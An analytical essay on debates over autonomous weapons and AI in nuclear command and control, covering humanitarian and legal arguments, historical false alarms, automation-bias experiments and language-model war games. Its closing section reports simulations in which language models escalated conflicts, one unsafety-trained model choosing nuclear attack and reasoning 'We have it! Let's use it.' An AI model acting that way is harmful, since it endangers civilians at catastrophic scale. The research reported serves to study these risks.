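IPPNW's *Recommendations to the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) restates the medical case against nuclear weapons. The blast crushes people and ruptures their lungs, the heat burns exposed skin, and separate fires can merge into a firestorm. Radiation destroys bone marrow, so people who survived the explosion die of infection or internal bleeding. The explosion also wrecks hospitals and kills their staff, so IPPNW says no meaningful medical response is possible.

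Larger wars would kill mostly through hunger. IPPNW estimates that a war using less than 3 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons would kill more than 100 million people directly, cool the planet by about 1.3 degrees Celsius and bring famine to a third of the world's population. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people within two years. These famine estimates come from climate and crop models and depend heavily on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. The injuries nuclear weapons cause are more certain, because doctors recorded them in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

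AI would not make any of this worse once a bomb had exploded. Campaigners bring it into the argument because they think it makes an explosion more likely, and IPPNW lists it with cyberwarfare and the climate crisis as a "threat multiplier". The nuclear argument then runs:

1. Any use of nuclear weapons would be a catastrophe beyond adequate relief.
2. AI in nuclear command and control makes their use more likely.
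3. No benefit of the technology is worth that added risk.
4. Governments should therefore keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

A simple calculation shows why even a small change in risk matters:

expected deaths per year = annual probability of war × deaths if it happens

If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, raising its annual probability by one in 100,000 adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. By the same arithmetic, AI software that lowered the probability by the same amount, for example by filtering out false missile tracks, would save 1,000 expected lives a year. The medical evidence shows how deadly a nuclear war would be, but not whether AI makes one more likely. IPPNW asserts in its recommendations that AI would raise the risk but doesn't explain how. The chair's summary of the Vienna conference came closer to an explanation by mentioning that nuclear command networks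 are vulnerable to human error and cyberattack.

The argument from dignity, that a machine should not choose a person to kill, applies poorly to nuclear weapons because they do not select individuals. A nuclear weapon kills the soldiers, patients and children within its range alike, whether a president or a program gave the order. A president who approves a strike on a city does not weigh the inhabitants' lives one by one. Heyns complained in 2017 that algorithms make one person's death "indistinguishable from that of so many others", but that is at least as true of a nuclear attack that a human orders.

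The ICRC's concerns about agency and responsibility also apply to nuclear weapons. One can hold that only a person should make a decision as grave as a nuclear launch, and that somebody must answer for it. But human control helps the potential victims only if the person doubts the warning or refuses to launch, which makes this benefit part of the argument from consequences. Anti-nuclear groups also have to avoid suggesting that a launch would be acceptable as long as a human ordered it. IPPNW accordingly asks for both a "permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear command systems and the elimination of nuclear weapons.

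### The claim that autonomy protects civilians

In a working paper dated 4 November 2026, twelve days before the Geneva conference opened, the United States made a humanitarian argument for autonomy in weapons. Its central claim, quoted in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, is that appropriate use of autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". The working paper therefore argues that states would act contrary to the CCW's humanitarian purposes if they hampered responsible innovation. It also denies that anyone has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate.

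Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped fund, had made a bolder version of this claim years earlier. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he proposed that armed robots might one day behave more ethically than human soldiers. The standard was how soldiers actually behave, so the robots would not have to be perfect.

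Arkin considers that standard low. His *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) lists revenge for heavy losses, frustration, unclear orders and pleasure in killing among the explanations for war crimes. A robot would feel no anger or fear and would have no need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure about an approaching car may shoot because waiting could be fatal, but a commander can accept losing a machine that waits. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and he connects this failing with the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, an American warship. He concludes that there might be a moral duty to use robots if they came to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He compares this duty with Human Rights Watch's own view that armies fighting in cities should use precision-guided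 weapons.

Arkin expected robots to reach this standard "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations, working alongside soldiers in wars between states. His prototype had run only in simulation. Robots still had great difficulty recognising targets, and recognising people who had surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight. He called a ban premature and probably unenforceable, but he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

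The American government has relied more on weapons that already exist. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) describes five ways in which autonomy could help civilians:

- munitions that disarm or destroy themselves
- software that finds civilians in surveillance video
- better estimates of the damage an attack will do
- more accurate identification and engagement of targets
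- machines that give troops under fire more time to respond

One of its examples is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Another is a small guided bomb of about 200 pounds that uses radar and infrared sensors to search for and classify targets, so that a smaller warhead is enough.

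These examples make a good case for accuracy, since fewer and smaller explosions endanger fewer bystanders. They are weaker evidence for letting weapons choose their targets. A laser-guided bomb follows a spot of light that someone aims, so a person chose the bridge. Video analysis and damage estimates help people decide. The Phalanx gun selects its own targets, but in the paper's example these are incoming rockets and shells. The CBU-105, a cluster bomb, comes closer to the disputed weapons because its submunitions search for tanks and armoured vehicles. None of the examples is a weapon that selects individual people, which is what campaigners most want to prohibit.

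Two American research organisations have made more general versions of the reply. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argued that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what technology cannot do today. This is a fair objection to campaigners who predict that software will never understand a battlefield. CNA (2018) recommended that the Geneva talks focus on the outcome, preventing attacks on unintended targets, rather than on processes such as human control. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, argues that dignity depends on the process behind the use of force as well as the result.

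### The campaigners' reply

Some of the campaigners' answers are empirical. The ICRC observes that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane and precise warfare, yet today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to reports linking military AI to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza. This evidence counts against the promises but does not show that the technology caused the harm, because an army can destroy a city with any weapons if its orders allow it. A fair test would compare similar attacks in similar surroundings, with and without the autonomous function. Neither these sources nor the American paper of 2018 makes that comparison.

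A better reply concerns the number of attacks:

civilian harm = number of attacks × average harm per attack

The American claim and Stop Killer Robots' warnings about speed and readier use of force could both be right, because the claim is about the harm in each attack and the warnings are about the number of attacks. If autonomy halved the harm in each attack but let an army carry out three times as many attacks, total harm would rise by half.

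Human Rights Watch accepts that a machine would not act out of fear or anger, but replies that it would also lack compassion, which sometimes stops a soldier from firing. Both sides draw on *On Killing* (1995), by the former US Army Ranger Dave Grossman. Arkin cites it on atrocities, and Human Rights Watch quotes its claim that most men strongly resist killing, which some historians dispute. Neither side offers figures on whether compassion saves more civilians than fear and anger kill.

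Arkin's comparison also assumes a well-designed robot and an ordinary, flawed soldier. An abusive government could build a robot with no legal restraints that would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Arkin recognized part of this problem, since he listed among the objections to his proposal that armies might be reluctant to let robots refuse orders.

The two sides disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the ICRC wants to ban every autonomous weapon. Under their proposals, militaries could keep using guided bombs aimed by a person and guns that shoot down rockets, and so keep most of the benefits that the United States described in 2018.

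The moral disagreement would remain even if careful comparisons showed that a weapon which selects people kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. Arkin would see a possible duty to use it, while Human Rights Watch would still want to prohibit it, because its objection does not depend on the weapon making errors. Campaigners would then be asking civilians in a war zone to accept a greater risk so that a human makes the decision. They might reply that a firm rule against machine killing protects more people in the long run, but that is another forecast about consequences. Someone who holds the argument from dignity strictly has to accept the additional civilian deaths, much as an opponent of torture accepts that people may sometimes die because of a refusal to torture.

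## The legal argument and the reply that existing law is enough

Campaigners also make a legal case, because a government that doubts the argument from dignity can still accept that its forces must obey international humanitarian law. That law requires attackers to make certain judgements about an attack. Campaigners argue that an autonomous weapon cannot make these judgements and that its users are often too far removed from the strike to make them either. Courts may then find nobody to punish when civilians die. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic first developed this case in *Losing Humanity* (2012). Governments that oppose a treaty, and several American lawyers, reply that existing law already forbids everything that should be forbidden.

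### The rules on attack, applied to one weapon

Most of the argument concerns three rules. Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would break either of the other two rules.

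Human Rights Watch's *Sweden Should Oppose Killer Robots* (2025) cites the UN's report that loitering munitions hunted down fighters in Libya. These weapons, such as the Harpy, circle in search of a target. Suppose a commander learns that an enemy rocket launcher, mounted on a lorry, is somewhere in a town, and releases a loitering munition to search four square kilometres for up to forty minutes. It will dive at the first vehicle whose shape and heat match a stored profile of the launcher, and nobody will look at the vehicle before the munition strikes.

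The engineers who wrote the profile made part of the judgement that the vehicle is a military object, perhaps years earlier and with no particular town in mind. The commander made another part by concluding that the launcher was probably there and that few other vehicles would resemble it. The munition only compares a sensor reading with the profile. If a fire engine with a raised ladder fits the profile, the munition will hit it without any person having considered that particular vehicle.

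Distinction is harder still if the profile describes people. Fighters without uniforms are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and there is no agreed definition of what that includes. Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and their game, while a machine might detect two armed individuals and a third person charging at it. Human Rights Watch's prediction that no technical fix would close this gap looks weaker now that AI models can describe such a scene from a photograph. It is more difficult to do this from the air, through smoke, with software that fits in a cheap munition, especially if fighters know what the sensors look for and hide their weapons.

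Proportionality requires an estimate of the people nearby. Ignoring the protection that walls give, a rough version is:

expected civilians within lethal range = people per square metre × lethal area

A warhead that is lethal out to 15 metres covers about 700 square metres. In a district with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, an average of three or four people would be within that area. In a market ten times as crowded, there would be 35. The commander who releases the munition doesn't know where the lorry will be, so the average is the best figure available. The military advantage can change too, since a launcher that has fired all its rockets is worth less than a loaded one. Human Rights Watch makes the same point with the example of an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city just as a school bus drives into view. It doubts that anyone could program the aircraft to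 keep weighing the leader's importance against the changing risk to civilians.

The law leaves the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage to human judgement. The ICRC's commentary calls it a matter of "common sense and good faith" for commanders, and the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. Human Rights Watch argues from these standards that a person has to decide. But the standards also help its opponents, because they depend on what the attacker could have known at the time. A commander who made a careful estimate before release may have obeyed the law even if the munition then strikes a lorry in a market.

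The duty of precaution continues after release. With a working video link, an operator could see the market and stop the attack, but without one nobody can. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed version of these rules, requires attackers to cancel an attack once the problem "becomes apparent", which is unlikely if nobody is watching. A defender of the weapon can say that the duty covers only what is feasible, but the better reading, which favours the campaigners, is that choosing the weapon is itself part of taking precautions. A commander therefore needs a good reason to pick a weapon that nobody can recall when a recallable one is available.

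### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose an autonomous munition hits a bus and kills twenty passengers. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) reviews the possible defendants in such cases and finds that most would probably escape liability.

A crime normally consists of a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. The munition has no state of mind, international courts try only human beings, and punishment would neither deter a machine nor mean anything to it. The commander and the operator ordered the search but not the attack on the bus. Human Rights Watch argues that they are directly guilty only if they used the weapon intending to commit a crime, such as killing civilians.

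Prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, under which superiors are guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Here Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles:

- The subordinate must have committed a crime, and a machine cannot.
- The commander must have known of the danger, or have had information alarming enough to require an inquiry.
- The commander must have been able to prevent or punish the act, but the weapon may act too fast to stop and is beyond punishment.
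- The commander must have had effective control, which a broken link or a software fault may remove.

Programmers and manufacturers seldom intend or foresee a particular unlawful strike, so criminal charges would rarely apply. Civil suits face other barriers, which the report illustrates with American law. The US military is immune from claims over its combat activities and over acts in foreign countries. Its contractors are also immune if they built the weapon to government specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Even without these immunities, victims would have to prove a defect in very complex software. A no-fault scheme could compensate them without such proof, but Human Rights Watch objects that it would not assign blame to anyone and would do little to deter unlawful strikes.

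The report concedes that responsibility would fall "relatively easily" on the state that used the weapon, so the gap is in individual criminal guilt. Older weapons can already leave that gap. If a guided missile's fin breaks and the missile falls on a bus, there may be no criminal either. The argument supports a special rule only if autonomous weapons would turn such rare accidents into a regular part of how armies fight. That is plausible for weapons whose users cannot predict what they will hit, but much less plausible for a munition with a narrow target profile used over an empty road.

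Criminal law is also somewhat stricter than the report suggests. In the case of Stanislav Galić, the general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who released the munition knowing that it often confused lorries with buses could be guilty under that standard, though the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's mistake puts commanders on notice about every robot of the same model, and leaves the question open. If courts decided that it does, the accountability gap would be widest for the first failure of its kind and would narrow with each later one. Governments could write that rule into their military codes without banning any weapons, although it would not help the victims of the first failure.

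### Public conscience and the right to life

Campaigners also rely on more general sources of law, including the Martens clause. It provides that where no treaty covers a case, people remain under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch devoted a report to the clause, *Heed the Call* (2018).

The clause began as a compromise at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where great and small powers disagreed about how much authority an occupying army should have over the local population. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens broke the stalemate with a text that let people resisting an occupation appeal to general principles where the new treaty did not protect them. Negotiators have since put versions of it into the Geneva Conventions and most weapons treaties, including the CCW.

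Lawyers read the clause in three ways. On the narrowest reading, it means only that customary law still applies when a treaty does not mention something. Human Rights Watch finds this unsatisfactory because it makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. On the widest reading, those words are independent legal standards, and a weapon that violates either is unlawful. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, using the clause to settle doubts about what other rules mean.

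For the Martens Clause to outlaw autonomous weapons by itself, the campaign needs the widest reading of the clause and must show what the public conscience dictates. As evidence, Human Rights Watch cited opinion polls, open letters from scientists and religious leaders, and the 26 states that supported a pre-emptive ban by July 2018. But 26 is a small minority of the world's states, and Horowitz's experiments showed that the polling is not firm. No international court has ever declared a weapon unlawful based on the clause alone. The clause works better as a reason to write new law, and Human Rights Watch falls back on this use when it says that, "at a minimum", the clause gives states factors to consider.

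The right to life has a firmer legal basis, because it appears in a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which forbids arbitrary killing. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the covenant, said in its 2018 General Comment 36 on the right to life that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless they have established that such use respects that right. This puts the burden of proof on the government that wants the weapon, but a government that meets it may go ahead.

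In war, a killing is generally arbitrary if it breaks humanitarian law, so the covenant adds little to the three duties already described. The covenant matters more in policing, where force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force is allowed only as a last resort to protect life. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, Human Rights Watch extends the case to demonstrations, where peaceful people may wear masks and helmets or carry mock weapons, and officers have to distinguish someone who started a fight from someone who defended themselves. The committee took a stricter position on assemblies, concluding in General Comment 37 (2020) that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at them. Humanitarian law has no comparable statement about the battlefield.

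### Meaningful human control and the two-tier treaty

In 2013, Article 36 proposed a standard that addresses most of these problems. It asked that a person have meaningful control over each individual attack, and later that year it gave diplomats a list of three requirements. The people responsible must have enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; a person must take a positive action to start the attack; and the people responsible must be accountable for the outcome. The commander in the example took a positive action by releasing the munition, but did not know which vehicle it would hit or who would be standing beside it.

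The standard has since become more detailed. Human Rights Watch divides it into three kinds of component. The decision-making components include the operator's understanding of how the system works. The technological components are predictability, reliability and the ability to intervene. The operational components limit the area, the time and the types of target. These operational limits matter most when a weapon has no radio link. If the munition may search only one street for five minutes, the commander can look at that street beforehand and make a judgement that will probably still hold when the munition strikes.

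Campaigners propose a two-tier treaty based on this standard. The first tier would prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people keep control of them in use. Human Rights Watch would add a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, to cover technologies the drafters fail to foresee. Under this design, a munition that targets armed men would be illegal everywhere, while one that targets rocket launchers might be legal over an empty road but would probably need much tighter limits over a town.

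The wording of the first tier can greatly affect which weapons are banned. The ICRC would ban weapons that target humans "directly", which leaves room for attacks on military vehicles with people inside. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has asked for a ban on weapons that target people "by design or in practice". The words "in practice" might cover a munition that attacks lorries. The draft text from the CCW's expert group has provisions on human control but no prohibition on anti-personnel systems. Stop Killer Robots regards this as a critical omission. It also worries that years of discussion about compliance with existing law have played down the wider importance of human control.

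The campaigners' position has changed. Docherty (2018), in *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, told diplomats that requiring meaningful human control was effectively the same as prohibiting weapons without it, so the change on that point is mostly one of language. The change on regulation is substantive. In 2015 Human Rights Watch argued against allowing autonomous weapons in limited circumstances and compared them with cluster munitions. It recalled that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a lone military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies then fired them into populated areas. The second tier's limits on area and duration could fail in the same way, because a losing army would be tempted to stretch them.

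### The case that existing law is enough

The most direct legal reply to *Losing Humanity* came within three months, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013). Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College but wrote in a personal capacity, accused Human Rights Watch of confusing two kinds of rule. Some rules make a weapon unlawful in itself. Biological weapons, for example, are illegal even against enemy soldiers. Other rules govern how an attacker uses a lawful weapon, and these prohibit shooting a civilian with a rifle.

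On this view, an autonomous weapon is unlawful in itself if, for instance, nobody can direct it at a military target or it causes unnecessary suffering. Some conceivable designs would fail this test, and customary law already prohibits them, even for states that have joined no relevant treaty. The legality of other designs would depend on where they were used. As with the rifle, a commander may be at fault for releasing the munition over the town, but that is no reason to forbid its use in a desert. Schmitt also argued against the campaigners that if autonomous weapons cannot meet the legal standards, they are illegal without a treaty, and if some of them can, a complete ban goes too far.

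He also thought that campaigners were opposing weapons no government planned to build, ones that would hunt people down without limits on area or type of target. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", along with training and controls that operators could readily understand. He accepted that weapons might malfunction, as catapults did, but thought the idea of robots taking on a life of their own came from Hollywood. He considered enemy hacking the only real risk.

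Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, went on to describe the military disadvantages of a ban in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They expected enemies to jam or hack the links between drones and their pilots, and combat to become too fast for human operators. Remote control also takes many people, by some estimates at least 55 for one Predator drone. They wrote that the law of armed conflict balances winning against limiting harm, that misreading it could upset this balance, and that it was never meant to ensure a fair fight. They also argued that every weapon involves human judgement, since someone programs it and someone decides to use it in a particular place.

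The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman were more concerned with how rules develop. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they argued that a ban would not work and proposed codes of conduct that would evolve gradually from the traditional principles on weapons. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they accepted that autonomous weapons might need special regulation. But nobody yet knew how much automation might reduce the harm of war, and they thought it morally wrong to give up any possible gains.

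In its November 2026 working paper, the United States denied that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate and argued that humanitarian law already applies to them. Edwards reports that it proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding document, which governments could adopt and revise more quickly than a treaty as technology and military practice change. Such a document would also avoid separate legal regimes for states that ratify a treaty and states that don't.

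Schmitt is right to distinguish between weapons and their use, and the distinction refutes the broadest claim in *Losing Humanity*, that robots with complete autonomy could never comply with the law. It is a weaker objection to the two-tier proposal, which already treats weapons differently according to what they target and how people use them.

His dilemma is weaker. Governments often write treaties about weapons that general rules arguably already cover, because those rules leave each government to judge its own case. States agreed a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, although a ban on causing unnecessary suffering had existed since 1899. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the British NGO takes its name, obliges parties to review the legality of new weapons, but each state conducts its own reviews and few publish the results. A shared rule would let outsiders compare a weapon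 with an agreed limit. The ICRC adds that clear rules would save developers from expensive redesigns.

The objection that a ban is premature is now much weaker. Schmitt wrote in 2013 that no such weapon had left the drawing board, but the ICRC now describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading. The American paper itself cites state practice as evidence of the weapons' benefits.

Non-binding rules have the advantage of speed, but governments can also loosen them quickly. Human Rights Watch's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* described the Pentagon's 2012 policy as a general prohibition lasting only five to ten years, with loopholes. Treaties are harder to undo, but a modest guideline that the United States and Russia follow could protect more people than a strict treaty that both ignore.

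Much of the remaining dispute concerns timing. Both sides accept that people, not machines, must comply with the law. Schmitt and Thurnher think the necessary human judgement is exercised in programming the weapon and deciding to deploy it, while campaigners want a judgement that still fits the facts when the weapon strikes. Existing rules do not specify how long before a strike that judgement may be made or how large an area it may cover. This gap is the best legal argument for a new instrument, but "meaningful human control" does not set those limits either. Negotiators would have to set them or leave the judgement to commanders, as the law does now.

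### The law on nuclear weapons

Anti-nuclear groups draw on different legal texts. In the early 1990s, IPPNW and other organisations campaigned through the World Court Project for the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to rule on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly requested an opinion in 1994, and the court gave it in July 1996. The court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that passage, and the president's casting vote carried it.

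The campaign against killer robots also draws on the opinion. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* quotes the court's description of the Martens clause as "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". Yet the clause did not lead the court to declare even nuclear weapons unlawful in every case, which suggests it is unlikely to outlaw autonomous weapons.

The judges did agree unanimously on the duty to disarm. Article VI of the NPT obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The court read this as a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. Enforcing the duty has proved difficult. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only the cases against India, Pakistan and the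 United Kingdom went forward, and the court dismissed them in 2016, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed.

The TPNW is far clearer. It forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. By the end of 2025 it had 74 parties and another 25 signatories, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*. The *Monitor* estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states, all outside the treaty, hold 12,187 warheads.

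In General Comment 36, right after the paragraph on autonomous weapons, the Human Rights Committee stated that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with respect for the right to life and may amount to an international crime. The committee went further than the ICJ, because it made no exception for a state fighting for its survival. But neither the committee's comments nor the court's advisory opinions are binding in themselves, and China has never ratified the covenant that the committee interprets.

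None of these four texts mentions AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The ICJ dealt with the threat and use of nuclear weapons, and Article VI deals with negotiations. The Human Rights Committee put its views on autonomous and nuclear weapons side by side without connecting them. The TPNW comes closest because it bans assistance. Norwegian People's Aid counts technical support for another country's nuclear forces as assistance, so a party that helped an ally build AI for nuclear targeting would probably break the treaty.

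Humanitarian law applies to part of the system. American guidance from 2013 requires nuclear plans to respect distinction and proportionality, so software that proposes targets or estimates casualties would inform judgements that the law already governs. Britain and France have joined Additional Protocol I but maintain that its new rules cover only conventional weapons. Humanitarian law applies less directly to warning software, because such software reports an attack by someone else and does not choose a target.

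A less famous agreement, from 1971, is closer to the campaigners' concern. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An AI system that made a false alarm more likely would be hard to reconcile with that promise. But the agreement binds only Washington and Moscow, does not require human control of warning or launch, and obliges each side to improve its safeguards only "as it deems necessary".

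## The evidence campaigners cite

Campaigners rely on past false alarms, experiments with people and with language models, and reports from recent wars. They use this evidence because outsiders cannot directly measure whether AI makes a false nuclear warning or an unlawful strike more likely. The warning systems are secret, and no false warning has yet started a nuclear war.

### Three false alarms

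On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data simulating an attack into the live warning system. Officers called an emergency conference and checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches. Within about six minutes, the officers concluded there was no attack. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him.

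On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed missiles launched from Soviet submarines, and the number kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed nothing, and the sensor sites confirmed that they had detected no launches. A failed computer chip, which cost 46 cents according to the Future of Life Institute, was putting the digit 2 where zeros belonged in routine messages. The fault recurred three days later.

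The most famous case is the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Just after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The software rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had detected nothing. He also admitted he had been far from certain. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute gave Petrov's family a $50,000 award in his memory.

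Campaigners conclude that a person can doubt a warning that a computer classifies as valid. In all three cases, people did check a different sensor or consider whether the reported attack made sense. However, none of these systems used AI in the modern sense, and the false data in 1979 came from a human mistake. Software can also compare satellite data with radar, and a program trained on cloud reflections might have prevented the 1983 alarm if its developers had foreseen that angle of sunlight.

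Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would be harder to automate safely. A programmer could write a rule that dismisses any attack with only five missiles, but an enemy who learned of the rule could begin an attack with five. More political context might not have helped either. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad, so software that included this information might have rated an attack as more plausible. It's also unclear how close the world came to war in 1983, because Petrov's job was to report a warning, and others would have decided whether to launch.

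### Why nearly every alarm is false

Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that sensors pick up 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket tests, large fires and glints of sunlight, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack. If the software detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly raises the alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events, it will raise about one false alarm a year and detect a real attack about once in a thousand years. The figure of 1,000 events is plausible, since a 1980 report by the US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted about 3,700 routine conferences on missile displays in eighteen months.

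The expected numbers per year are:

false alarms = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

real alarms = 1,000 × 0.000001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.001

About one alarm in 1,000 is therefore real. If AI cut the false-positive rate tenfold, there would be one false alarm every ten years instead of one a year, and about one alarm in 100 would be real. This would be a considerable gain, because any false alarm could lead to a disastrous mistake. But an officer on a three-year posting who saw an alarm would probably never have seen one before, and might take it more seriously than it deserves, since about 99 in 100 would still be false.

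A second sensor can help far more than a tenfold improvement in the first. If a satellite and a radar each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of harmless events, and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only one harmless event in a million. About half of the alarms that both sensors confirm would then be real. This is why the American warning system relies on two independent kinds of sensor. AI that merges data from the two sensors before anyone sees it could weaken this protection, because one software fault might corrupt both sets of data.

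The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. In a severe crisis that chance might be one in 1,000 per event, and about half of the alarms from the original single-sensor system would then be real. The estimate of that chance has to come from a judgement about the enemy's intentions, because no sensor can measure it. A government that wrongly believes war is imminent will therefore find a false alarm much more convincing.

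### Experiments on automation bias

Whether officers would trust a better system too much is partly a psychological question. Kimball quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, who warned that using AI to merge many data sources "may create false confidence" in the information behind nuclear decisions.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, responded to advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

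When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The differences are fairly small, and switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

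In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these trials, including those in which the AI was right, against 9.0 per cent for the public. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

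Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues describe a fatal example from 1988, when the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it and shot the airliner down. Campaigners who cite only automation bias leave out this risk.

The cadet results suggest that training may reduce automation bias, but they cannot prove it. The researchers ran the two surveys three years apart, and the cadets volunteered in return for course credit and already knew more about AI than the other survey's respondents. The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, following bad advice. It could not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert, which in nuclear warning would mean missing an attack.

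In both experiments, the AI's advice was right or wrong at random, so participants had no chance to build up trust in it, as operators in a warning centre can. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is the best experimental support for the worry about rare alarms, because operators have good reason to trust a system that has been right for years, until it fails.

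### War games played by language models

If people sometimes follow bad advice, the kind of advice AI would give matters. Several research groups have tested this by putting language models in charge of fictional countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each lead a nation for fourteen simulated days. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. The models picked from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

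Average escalation scores rose in every combination of model and scenario, although most of the increases were not statistically significant. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of its actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attack in about 7 per cent of its actions, and one of its stated reasons was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete.

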